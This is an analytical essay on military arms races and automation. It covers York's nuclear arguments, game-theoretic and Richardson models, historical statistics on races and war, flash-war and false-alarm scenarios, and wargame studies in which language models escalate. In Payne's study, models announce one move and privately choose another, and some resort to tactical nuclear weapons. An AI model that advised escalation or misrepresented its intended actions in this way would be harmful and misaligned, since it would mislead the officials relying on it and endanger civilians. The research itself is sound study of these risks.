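York had set out the main idea six years earlier in *National Security and the Nuclear Test Ban* (1964), written with Jerome Wiesner, who had been President Kennedy's science adviser. They measured security by the harm the Soviet Union could do to Americans if it chose to attack and accept the retaliation. In the early 1950s, a Soviet attack with fission bombs would have caused millions of casualties. Hydrogen bombs raised the figure to tens of millions by the late 1950s, and missiles raised it to around 100 million by 1964. American military power grew throughout those years. Soviet power grew too, and the Soviet Union was even more exposed than the United States.

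These were rough estimates. *Herbert York's statement to Subcommittee on Arms Control, under Senate Foreign Relations* (1970) gives a different figure for the early 1950s, tens of millions. But the direction of the change is not in doubt, because the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons before 1949.

Wiesner and York did not think defences could reverse the trend. The defenders won the Battle of Britain by shooting down about 10 per cent of the attacking force on each raid. At that rate, a bomber delivered only about ten loads before it was lost. But if an attacker has ten nuclear missiles for every important target, a defence that stops 90 per cent of them still lets one through to each. Wiesner and York concluded that the dilemma had "no technical solution", a phrase that the ecologist Garrett Hardin used at the start of *The tragedy of the commons* (1968).

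York's Senate testimony gives an example of this process. The Soviet Union had placed about 70 anti-missile interceptors around Moscow. The United States responded by putting several separately aimed warheads on each of its missiles, which would add around 5,000 warheads to those pointed at the Soviet Union. Even if every interceptor worked, they would stop only about 70 of these. Soviet engineers then developed multiple warheads too, and American officials cited these as a reason to build an anti-missile system.

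But York thought that developments within a country also drove the race. American engineers had begun work on multiple warheads because other American engineers were designing a missile defence, and each group took the other's progress as a challenge. In passages from his book quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *The Wisdom of Herb York*, he wrote that the technological side of the race had "a life of its own" and that unilateral American decisions had set the pace for most of its steps. If he was right, a country that leads an arms race can't blame its rivals for all of it.

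Wiesner and York's measure of security is the weak point in this argument, because it counts how many people an attack would kill but not how likely an attack is. A rise in possible casualties from 5 million to 100 million would still leave Americans safer on average if the yearly chance of an attack fell by more than a factor of twenty. That chance may have fallen a great deal, because neither government could expect to gain from a war. In *Science, technology and the arms race*, Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist who thought the arms race threatened civilisation, reluctantly gave the nuclear balance "at least partial credit" for the absence of all-out war (Panofsky, 1981). Nobody knows how much credit it deserves, since several decades without a nuclear war could also be luck.

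The nuclear arms race has not ended in oblivion. The world's nuclear stockpile peaked at around 70,000 warheads in 1986 and has since fallen by more than four-fifths. Wiesner and York had predicted a downward spiral only if the great powers kept looking for technical solutions alone, and those powers eventually negotiated. The treaty they defended in 1964 did less than they hoped. It banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, and total testing then increased, according to The New York Review of Books.

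### The "pre-programmed president"

Near the end of his book, York turned from the number of weapons to the time available for decisions. He wrote that the job of judging whether "Doomsday has arrived" seemed likely to pass to an automatic device or to "a pre-programmed president" following an analyst's old orders (Today in Science History, *Herbert F. York Quotes*).

He reasoned in his testimony that accurate missiles with several warheads each could destroy an enemy's missiles in their silos. A government that feared this, and didn't trust its defences, would plan to launch its own missiles as soon as its sensors reported an attack. It would then have between a few minutes and about 20 minutes to decide, too little time to rule out a false alarm. The Soviet Union would face the same pressure, so Americans' survival would depend partly on the quality of Soviet computers.

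York was right about the false alarms. The Los Angeles Times' *The Risk of World Suicide in an Age of Great Speed* reports that more than 100 possible missile attacks appeared on American military screens between 1981 and 1985, and that operators sometimes needed up to 30 minutes to confirm that a signal was false. Some of the checks would so have taken longer than York's 20 minutes. But people did have time to make them, and no government is known to have let a computer decide on a nuclear launch.

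A country whose forces can survive an attack doesn't have to fire on warning. A passage on the blog Isegoria, apparently by the strategist Thomas Schelling, makes this point about submarines, mobile missiles and hardened silos. Spending on missile protection and on better warning are partly substitutes. York's argument therefore holds only if there is little time to decide and the enemy could destroy the weapons before they are fired.

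The pre-programmed president is the more realistic half of his prediction. According to the Arms Control Association's *‘Skynet’ Revisited*, current American plans for nuclear command might leave people with the final authority to launch, while machines do most of the work of judging the enemy's intentions and narrowing down the responses. A president who picks from a list that software has drawn up in two minutes still makes a decision, but a much smaller one than it appears. Automated weapons that react in seconds could put commanders under similar pressure in an ordinary war.

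### Two games

York described an arms race but didn't explain why sensible governments would join one. Game theory offers an explanation. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) traces arms control to the recognition that war is a nonzero-sum game, in which adversaries can gain or lose together. Suppose two states each choose to race or to restrain themselves. The result depends on how they rank the four possible outcomes.

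| Outcome for a state | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| It leads alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both restrain themselves | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It falls behind alone | 1 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, the state scores 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, it scores 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Both states therefore race and score 2 each, although each would have scored 3 if neither had raced. In Hofstadter's (1985) version with money, two people who cooperate get $3 each, two who defect get $1 each, and someone who defects alone gets $5 while the other gets nothing. Trust doesn't help, because a player who is certain that the other will cooperate still does better by defecting.

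The stag hunt takes its name from a story by Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag together or chase a hare alone. Here a state would rather that nobody raced than that it led alone, perhaps because a lead is expensive and makes its neighbours nervous. The best choice now depends on what the rival will do. Let *p* be the probability that the rival restrains itself:

- Restraint is worth 4*p* on average, since it gives 4 if the rival also holds back and 0 if not.
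- Racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which is 2 + *p*.

Restraint is better when 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, which means *p* must be more than two-thirds. Two governments that both want peace will therefore race if each is only 60 per cent confident that the other will show restraint. Each will then take the other's weapons as evidence that its doubts were justified.

The threshold depends heavily on how bad it is to fall behind. If that outcome were worth 1 instead of 0, restraint would be the better choice once *p* passed one-half. A state can make falling behind less harmful by hardening its airfields or buying interceptors, and it may then be able to risk restraint when it could not before. This gives even a state that doesn't want to win a reason for some kinds of matching. Inspections could change *p* itself by giving each government better evidence of what the other is doing.

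Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the US Air Force, opposed limiting machines that make lethal decisions. He doubted that America's opponents would accept the same limit, and thought that adopting it would give them "a huge advantage", as Winslow Myers quotes him in *Old and New Thinking*. Kendall's reasoning fits both games, since a state that expects its rival to race should race in either. The games differ only in what a state would want if its rival agreed to stop, and Kendall did not say what he would want in that case. Hegseth seems to rank a lone lead first when he talks about decades of dominance.

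Even the prisoner's dilemma is less hopeless if the states play it repeatedly. Say each holds back as long as the other does, but races forever after the first betrayal. A state that cheats gains 1 in the first round (4 instead of 3) and loses 1 in every later round (2 instead of 3). It gains nothing overall if each round counts at least half as much as the one before. The threat of racing deters cheating only if the other side would notice and could still respond. If a lead in military AI would be decisive, as some people believe, there would be no later rounds. That belief doesn't fit drones well, because Russia and Ukraine have copied each other quickly.

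### Which game states are in

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the American political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard explanation of why an arms race can leave every side less safe. He thought the danger depended largely on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether defensive weapons look different from offensive ones.

If attacking is easier, a lead is tempting and falling behind is terrifying, so states that only want to be safe still behave as if they were in the prisoner's dilemma. If defending is easier, a state can tolerate a neighbour with somewhat larger forces. Jervis combined this with the question of telling the two kinds of weapon apart:

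| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons look alike | Most dangerous: fear alone can start a race | States threaten each other, but all could be safe at once |
| Weapons look different | Attack is tempting, but preparations for it give warning | Safest: a state can protect itself without alarming anyone |

York's testimony illustrates how hard it is to tell whether a weapon is meant for a first strike. Supporters of an American missile defence said in 1969 that the Soviet multiple-warhead missile must be, because its warheads were large enough to destroy missile silos, whereas America's smaller warheads were harmless to silos. York pointed out that accuracy matters much more than size against a silo. An American warhead of 200 kilotons would have a 95 per cent chance of destroying one if it usually landed within an eighth of a nautical mile. The common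 estimate at the time was a quarter of a mile, and accuracy over distance had improved 400-fold in 25 years. A careful Soviet planner would have assumed that the American warheads would threaten Soviet silos within a few years.

Software makes this problem worse. An engineer can change which targets a drone attacks, or let it attack without approval, and nothing an observer could photograph would change. An update could make a large fleet of remotely piloted drones autonomous. These weapons therefore belong in the top row of the table.

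Autonomous weapons are probably too broad a category to favour either attack or defence overall. On the ground in Ukraine, small drones have mostly helped the defender, since vehicles and groups of soldiers who move in the open near the front rarely get far. Other uses favour whoever strikes first. In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled 117 drones into Russia in lorries and attacked bombers parked at several air bases, some of them thousands of kilometres from the border. A country that fears such an attack has a reason to build shelters, which threaten nobody, but also a reason to strike early.

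A third country can also upset the balance. York argued that an American defence against 50 to 100 Chinese missiles would need thousands of interceptors, because China could aim all its missiles at one small area. Soviet planners would then need more warheads to get past those interceptors, even though they were meant for China's missiles. Similarly, China could respond to drones that the United States bought after watching the war between Russia and Ukraine.

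### When a race settles and when it runs away

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and Quaker who drove an ambulance in the First World War, was interested in how large a race would become. He described the arms of two rivals, *x* and *y*, with a pair of equations:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = kx − ay + g

The left-hand side is how fast a state's arsenal grows. The constant *k* measures how strongly each state reacts to the other's weapons, *a* measures how much the cost of its own weapons holds it back, and *g* is the pressure to arm that doesn't depend on the size of the rival's arsenal, such as pressure from an old grievance. Richardson let these numbers differ between the two states, but the equations are easier to follow if both states have the same ones.

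The arsenals stop growing when the right-hand sides are zero. For identical states, this happens at *x* = *y* = *g*/(*a* − *k*). If *a* and *g* are both 1 and *k* is 0.9, each side settles at 1/0.1, or 10. If *k* is 1.1, there is no such level, because each state's reaction to its rival always outweighs the drag of its own costs. Starting from nothing, the two cases develop like this:

| Time | Arms of each state, k = 0.9 | Arms of each state, k = 1.1 |
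|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.3 | 17 |
| 20 | 8.6 | 64 |
| 50 | 9.9 | 1,474 |

A small change in how states react can therefore turn a race that levels off into one that doesn't. Even when the race levels off either way, lowering *k* from 0.9 to 0.8 halves the final level of arms, from 10 to 5.

Jervis suggested asking whether a state has to spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack, which is close to asking whether *k* is above 1. Ukraine's interceptor drones cost a few thousand dollars and shoot down Russian drones that cost tens of thousands, so Ukraine can offset each dollar with much less than a dollar. An army that fires a Patriot missile worth several million dollars at the same drone spends far more than a dollar for each dollar the drone cost.

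In 2015, many scientists and technologists signed an open letter saying that if any major power pushed ahead with AI weapons, a global arms race would be "virtually inevitable". They reasoned that autonomous weapons need no costly or rare materials and would become cheap to mass-produce (Common Dreams, 2015). In Richardson's model, low cost lowers *a*, the restraint that expense puts on each side, which makes a runaway race more likely. But countermeasures would also be cheap, and they can lower *k*, the strength of each side's reaction to the other's arms, so "virtually inevitable" was too strong.

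Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind* attributes much of the push for these weapons to contractors who hope for profits and commanders who fear falling behind. The profit motive belongs in *g*, the part of the buildup that does not depend on the rival, as does the competition between York's engineers and their own colleagues. If *g* accounts for most of the buildup, a rival's offer to stop would not slow it much.

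Richardson applied the model to the years before 1914. Military spending by France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary rose from about £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913, and the yearly increases grew roughly in line with the total, as his equations predicted. But there were only four increases, and many other curves would fit them. Researchers who later tried to fit the model to the Cold War often found that a country's own previous budget predicted its next one better than its rival's spending did. Richardson thought the equations described what people would do if they didn't stop to think.

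### Trading safety for speed

An arms race is dangerous because of the number of weapons it produces, but it can also make the weapons themselves more dangerous if the people building them skip tests to save time. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Their model was about powerful AI, not drones, but it is simple enough to try on other technologies.

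Several teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a level of ability, which is partly luck, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's speed is its ability minus its safety level, and the fastest team wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30 per cent chance of a disaster that ruins everyone. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 minus its *enmity*, so a team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as the disaster.

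If two teams know each other's ability and one is ahead by 0.4, the leader would like to be careful, but if it is too careful the other team can overtake it by taking more risks. The leader's safety level is therefore its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 1, the leader can choose a safety level of no more than 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster. At an enmity of 0.5, the team behind is less desperate to win, so the leader can raise its safety to 0.8 and the risk falls to 20 per cent.

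The lead varies from race to race. If abilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster works out as follows:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows anyone's ability | Everybody knows everyone's ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

Enmity between teams raises the risk. Extra teams also raise it, because the top two are then likely to be closer together. But if each team knows only its own ability and hardly minds losing, an extra team can slightly reduce the risk, since the winner will probably be more able. Surprisingly, information also raises the risk, because a team that can see a rival just behind it has more reason to gamble than one that doesn't know where it stands or even how able it is.

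In this model, the harm comes from information about ability, which doesn't rule out a benefit from other kinds of openness between states. Teams in the model can't observe each other's safety or make a deal about it, so the model can't show whether openness would help with either.

The model also assumes a single finishing line and a disaster that harms everyone equally, and neither assumption fits most drones. An army that fields badly tested drones may kill its own soldiers or the people in a particular village, but the race continues. The people at risk are often not the people who chose to hurry, so governments may be more willing to take the risk than the model predicts. The assumptions fit better for AI that helps to command large forces, where one failure could start a war.

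The role of enmity does carry over from the model. Hegseth's strategy treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", which is the same trade-off as in the model. An official who believes that a Chinese lead would be a catastrophe will accept a lot of unreliability to avoid it. In the model, this choice can be reasonable given the official's beliefs and still leave both countries in more danger than if they had feared each other less.

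### Whether races have led to war

The best-known statistics come from *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979) by Michael Wallace, a Canadian political scientist. He calculated how fast both sides' military spending had been growing before each of 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965.

| | Became wars | Did not | Share that became wars |
|---|---|---|---|
| After an arms race | 23 | 5 | 82% |
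| Without an arms race | 3 | 68 | 4% |

This is a very strong result for political science, and critics soon questioned it. Erich Weede objected that Wallace had counted each pair of countries as a separate case. The First World War was therefore counted as Germany against Russia, Germany against France, Germany against Britain and so on, and the two world wars supplied a large part of the evidence. Michael Altfeld objected to how Wallace identified races. Wallace multiplied the two sides' rates of growth, so one country arming very quickly could produce a high score even if the other was doing little.

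Paul Diehl tried to fix both problems in *Arms Races and Escalation: A Closer Look* (1983) by merging the overlapping disputes and counting only build-ups on both sides. The relationship between build-ups and war nearly disappeared. Only a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up became wars, and about three-quarters of the wars had no mutual build-up before them.

Susan Sample re-examined the disagreement in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997). She found that the link held up under better methods, though it was weaker than Wallace had reported. Some disputes looked like exceptions only because war between the same countries came later, within five years. Other exceptions came from the nuclear age. Her later work suggested that mutual build-ups were linked to war before 1945 but had little or no such effect afterwards. Critics of racing therefore can't simply apply the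 older figures to nuclear powers. Their opponents' argument, however, depends on nuclear deterrence continuing to work while automation changes the forces around it.

All these studies began with disputes, so their data would leave out any arms race that deterred a rival from starting a dispute. Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison addressed this in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (2005) by following pairs of rivals through time, whether or not they were in a dispute. They counted an arms race when both states increased their military spending or personnel by at least 8 per cent a year for three years. Rivals in a race were more likely both to get into disputes and to go to war, which counts against the idea that racing usually keeps the peace.

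By that test, the United States and China were not in an arms race in 2025, because China's official budget grew too slowly. But the test covers whole budgets and armies, so it would miss a race confined to drones.

None of this establishes that arms races cause wars. A government that expects a war will arm for it, so that expectation could cause both the race and the war. A later study by Rider, Michael Findley and Diehl, *Just Part of the Game?* (2011), found that races were associated with war mainly in rivalries that were already long-standing, which suggests that old hostility explains part of the link. To isolate the effect of racing, researchers would need to compare otherwise similar rivals, some of whom raced for reasons unrelated to the danger of war, and there are few such cases. An arms race is decent evidence that two countries are in danger, but it is much less certain how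 much of the danger would disappear if they stopped racing.

### When weakness invites attack

People who favour arming can also cite historical cases. Britain and France rearmed late in the 1930s, and Hitler took their reluctance as encouragement. In 1981 Britain announced that it would withdraw HMS *Endurance*, its patrol ship in the South Atlantic, and Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands the following April. When Russia seized Crimea in 2014, Ukraine's acting defence minister said that the country had only about 6,000 infantry ready for combat. Critics of racing can't explain these cases as spirals of mutual fear, because the victims had done too little to threaten their attackers.

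Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that the right response to a rival's arming depends on its motive, and that the wrong response makes things worse. Reassurance is right for a rival that is arming out of fear, because threats would make it more afraid. But a rival that is arming to take something will see reassurance as a sign that it won't be resisted. The usual examples are July 1914 for the first case and Munich in 1938 for the second. A government normally has to choose its response before it knows the rival's motive.

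Examples of countries attacked when they were weak support the case for leading an arms race less than its advocates suppose. Argentina invaded the Falklands because the islands were almost undefended, not because Britain lacked a lasting advantage over every rival. A modest garrison might have been enough to deter the invasion. Ukraine in 2014 needed an army that could fight, which is a reason to match rivals.

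A rival can also be both greedy and afraid. China wants Taiwan and also has reason to worry about American forces near its coast. The kind of weapons its opponents buy matters to such a rival. Sea mines and short-range drones could sink an invasion fleet in the Taiwan Strait, but they could not reach an air base deep inside China. A large stock of long-range autonomous drones could do both, so Chinese planners would have to prepare for strikes on the mainland even if Washington intended only to stop an invasion.

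## How automated forces could turn a crisis into a catastrophe

York's title, *Race to oblivion*, was close to literal, because an all-out nuclear war would have destroyed the countries that fought it. The meaning of "oblivion" is less clear for automated weapons. A battle between drone fleets might kill a few dozen sailors, or start a regional war that kills hundreds of thousands of people. A nuclear war could kill many millions, but human extinction would require that nobody survive.

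Automated forces could lead to disaster in four main ways. Two automated fleets could start fighting each other before anyone can intervene. Surveillance and strike drones could threaten a rival's nuclear weapons and tempt the rival to fire first. Warning software could report an attack that isn't happening, and its operators could believe the report. And a government or armed group could use swarms of cheap drones to kill civilians in large numbers.

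### Fighting faster than people can intervene

On 6 May 2010, trading programs that reacted to one another helped push the main American share index down by about 9 per cent, much of it within five minutes. The slide stopped soon after an automatic safeguard paused trading in one important market for five seconds. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre compared this "flash crash" with what automated weapons might do. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* lists "flash wars" among the new risks that analysts expect from military AI. Nobody has the power to pause two hostile navies the way an exchange can pause trading for everybody.

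A flash war can start only if both sides have let their weapons fire without human approval, the weapons are within range of each other, and actions taken under one side's rules for opening fire trigger the other's. Rival navies can't test in advance how their rules would interact, because neither will show its rules to the other.

In an invented crisis, Northland and Southland both claim a reef, and each has sent 40 uncrewed boats, some attack drones and one crewed command ship. Northland's boats are allowed to fire at anything that seems about to attack them. Southland's are allowed to launch a general attack if they lose two boats within two minutes.

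| Time | What happens | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | A Southland boat loses satellite navigation and drifts to within 300 metres of a Northland boat. | A wider gap between the fleets |
| 02:01 | Northland's software classifies the approach as a ramming attack, and the boat sinks the intruder. | A rule that a boat must first try to move away |
| 02:02 | Another Southland boat switches on its targeting radar to find the shooter. Two Northland boats treat this as preparation to fire, and sink it. | An agreement not to use targeting radar near the other fleet |
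| 02:03 | Southland's losses reach the threshold. Its boats and drones attack every Northland vessel they can find. | A threshold that alerts an officer instead of opening fire |
| 02:05 | Officers on both command ships see the first alerts. Each screen shows the other side attacking. | A direct line between the two ships |
| 02:06 | Northland's captain orders a ceasefire, but jamming keeps the order from half her boats. | Boats that stop firing when they lose contact |
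| 02:09 | A Southland drone hits Northland's command ship, 15 kilometres away, and kills 31 sailors. | A rule that only a person may approve attacks on crewed ships |
| 02:40 | Northland's admirals advise the president to bomb Southland's drone bases before a second wave takes off. | A president who waits for the boats' records |

Each side's rules look reasonable on their own, but together they turn a navigation fault into 31 deaths in nine minutes. The wider war starts only if the president takes the advice, and she has time to refuse it. The danger is that she will believe Southland attacked on purpose.

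Most of the remedies in the table have little downside, but some would put a navy at a disadvantage in a real battle. If boats stop firing when they lose contact, an enemy can disarm them with a jammer. A navy racing its rival may therefore leave these safeguards out.

Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, tested some of this in a wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. Players also changed how much autonomy they gave their systems in order to signal resolve. This is worrying because a government that increases autonomy to look determined also makes escalation harder to stop. Wong and her colleagues thought machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. The game was exploratory, so it shows that such escalation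 can happen but gives little evidence of how often it would.

### Threatening a rival's nuclear weapons

Submarines and mobile missiles let a nuclear-armed government wait out a doubtful warning, but only as long as its enemy can't find them. Software that searches satellite images and other sensor data could make them easier to find, and cheap long-range drones could make them easier to hit. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reported that experts brought together by RAND feared that better analysis would convince countries that their nuclear forces were vulnerable.

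A small improvement in a state's ability to find and destroy mobile launchers can greatly increase its chance of destroying them all. Suppose a state has 100 mobile launchers, and its enemy has a 90 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one. On average, ten survive, and the chance of destroying all 100 is about 1 in 38,000. If the enemy's chance against each launcher rises to 99 per cent, one survives on average, and the chance of destroying them all is about 37 per cent.

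Even then, an attacker would have a 63 per cent chance of facing retaliation, which no sensible government would accept. The calculation also assumes that launchers survive or are destroyed independently, although a single good decoy might save dozens. But the weaker state doesn't know its enemy's real figure. It may put its forces on higher alert, let local commanders launch without orders, or plan to fire on warning, as York feared. If it then expects war anyway, firing first may look like its least bad option.

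This path to nuclear war requires nuclear forces that are, or seem, vulnerable, a serious crisis, and a leader who would rather risk a nuclear exchange than wait. States can interrupt it by building more submarines, decoys and shelters, or by keeping their drones away from a rival's nuclear forces.

Ukraine's drone attack on Russian air bases in June 2025 is the nearest real case. It damaged part of Russia's nuclear force, since some of the bombers it hit can carry nuclear weapons, but Russia responded with conventional missiles and drones. That counts against the idea that any attack on nuclear forces leads to nuclear war. However, most of Russia's warheads are for missiles on land and in submarines, which the attack didn't hit, so Russia never had to fear losing its ability to retaliate.

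### False alarms and trust in machines

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five and partly because he didn't trust the new system. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alarm.

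Leaders have much more reason to believe an attack warning during a crisis, even if the warning system is no more accurate than usual. Imagine a system that never misses an attack and raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If the chance of a real attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, about 99 per cent of its alarms will be false. But if leaders in a crisis put the daily chance of attack at 1 in 100, they should be about 91 per cent sure that an alarm is real. Mistaking a false alarm for an attack would also be far more dangerous in a crisis.

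Operators who trust a machine too much make this worse. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The software had classified the Tornado as an incoming missile, and the battery's crew had very little time to question that classification.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested trust in machines more systematically in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People who knew nothing about AI were slightly wary of it, people who knew a little relied on it too much, and those who knew more balanced trust and caution better. The result suggests that a short training course could do more harm than none, although the participants weren't soldiers at a warning centre.

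A false alarm can start a nuclear war only if several safeguards also fail. The United States checks for an attack with two different kinds of sensor, heat-detecting satellites and ground radars, because the same fault is unlikely to affect both. A program that combined their data into a single assessment could remove that protection without anyone noticing. Military systems are also becoming more connected. According to Fujimoto and Benz, the Pentagon's strategy for using AI-assisted command to connect its forces includes nuclear command and communications as one of its five lines of effort.

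Denise Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, warns that AI could increase false alarms and that commanders may act on its recommendations instead of waiting for a detailed analysis. She gives no example of this happening. The warning is reasonable, but AI could also reduce false alarms if engineers use it to recognise causes such as sunlight on clouds.

### Language models as advisers

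AI can affect a nuclear decision without being connected to the missiles. It could advise people on when to escalate, as Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn pointed out in a RAND paper, *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018). Researchers have since tested language models, the technology behind chatbots, in many simulated crises.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) started this work. It tested five models in three starting situations, with ten runs of each combination. In each run, one model played all eight countries in a game of 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. All five models showed some escalation, often in sudden jumps. Nuclear attacks were rare. When the game began peacefully, they made up about 0.2 per cent of the actions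 of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 never chose them.

The exception was GPT-4-Base, an unfinished version without the usual training to be safe and follow instructions. About 7 per cent of its actions were nuclear, and one of its explanations read, "We have it! Let's use it." No company sold this model as a finished product, and all five models are now obsolete. The study is still useful for its warning that people advised by such systems may come to follow the advice with little thought, leaving the software effectively in charge.

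Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used newer models and a more realistic game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it would do, and then privately chose its actual move. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

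At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. The exception was a 40-turn game between two copies of GPT-5.2. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, however badly it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only about a quarter of nuclear moves. GPT-5.2 lost every open-ended game against the other models, mostly through restraint, but in games with a time limit it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won three-quarters of them.

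All-out nuclear war happened three times, but two of those wars resulted from random accidents that Payne had built into the simulation. An accident replaced a model's choice with a more violent one, and in both cases it moved GPT-5.2's choice to the top of the scale. A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that an accident could move a choice up by one to three steps when there were only nine steps between the point where accidents began and the top. The number of all-out wars therefore depends heavily on Payne's rule for accidents. But real wars have accidents too, and GPT-5.2 had already chosen extreme measures both times.

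Other results suggest that the design of the game matters at least as much as the model:

- League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, describe a border crisis that they ran at Lawrence Livermore, the laboratory York once directed. The models avoided war, even after one side got new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. There were only a few runs of each version.
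- Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the Rivera game with one small model. A short instruction to think about de-escalation cut its average escalation score by 57 per cent and ended its nuclear attacks.
- Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

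Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict these models in national security are premature. Their result could also support restricting them now, because if one sentence can make a model peaceful, another can make it aggressive, and an officer in a real crisis is quite likely to ask for a plan that wins.

In the largest test so far, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models questions based on 151 scenarios, repeating each question five times, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, every model chose nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. In Payne's games, the slightly older Claude Sonnet 4 had used tactical nuclear weapons 86 per cent of the time. The change of version may explain some of the gap, but the difference between the tests probably explains more,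 since Payne's models faced an opponent over many turns and were often losing.

The models in the benchmark threatened nuclear force in up to 22 per cent of answers, much more often than they used it. For 24 per cent of the escalation questions, the same model recommended a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. A staff officer who asked only once could not tell that a second try might produce different advice.

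None of these studies shows how a real government would behave. Ankit Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that wargames exist to study human judgment and that games between models provide evidence about models instead. They suspect that the models escalate because the published literature on nuclear strategy covers threats much more than backing down. In a real command, many people see a model's advice, some will disagree, and the president can call the other side.

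People aren't always more cautious than machines, though. European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) describes Proud Prophet, a 1983 American wargame in which human players ended up in a nuclear war that ruined the world. The game helped turn American policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) offers the best direct comparison, since 214 national security experts and several models played the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. Humans and models broadly agreed but differed on particular actions. More worryingly, it made no significant difference whether the researchers told a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths. Payne describes the models in this study as significantly more aggressive than the experts, which is a stronger claim than the one in the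 paper's summary.

Not all simulations end as Payne's did. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes model-based simulations in which nuclear use was usually limited and most conflicts ended in a pause, a stalemate or hard bargaining. Together, these studies are a good reason not to let a language model recommend nuclear options without close supervision, but they are poor evidence of how likely nuclear war is.

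### Swarms as weapons of mass killing

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has argued for years that small autonomous weapons could become weapons of mass destruction, because one person could launch a huge number of them. A swarm of these weapons finds its own human targets, so the death toll would not be limited by the number of people available to aim, as it is with rifles.

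A large state could carry out a mass killing with small drones. If one drone in five killed someone, killing 100,000 people would take 500,000 drones. At $500 each, they would cost $250 million, and at 200 grams of explosive each, they would need 100 tonnes. Russia and Ukraine each use more small drones than that in a year. Few armed groups could manage an attack on that scale, but at the same success rate, a group with 1,000 drones could kill 200 people in a crowd, which would be among the worst terrorist attacks on record. The Islamic State was already dropping grenades from modified commercial drones in Mosul in 2016 and 2017.

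Someone who wants to kill everybody in a district only needs software that can recognise a person. That software already exists, and it is much easier to make than the software an army needs if it wants to obey the law, which must tell a soldier from a farmer. Making autonomous weapons better at distinguishing soldiers from civilians therefore does nothing to reduce the danger of deliberate mass killing.

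States can already kill civilians in large numbers without swarms. In Rwanda in 1994, killers armed largely with machetes and clubs murdered at least 500,000 people in about 100 days. But that took many people willing to kill, and a government with a swarm would not have to recruit them. Human pilots do not always spare civilians, though. A United Nations commission of inquiry found in 2025 that Russian forces had committed crimes against humanity by hunting civilians with short-range drones around Kherson.

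To commit a massacre with a drone swarm, an attacker needs drones, explosives, and victims who can't take shelter or shoot the drones down. Nets, walls and interceptors all help, but mostly for people whose own government wants to protect them. Jamming would help less than it does now, because a drone that finds its own targets doesn't need a radio link. Explosives are probably easier than software to keep from armed groups, since anyone with a copy of the software can share it.

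### Why states may hold back

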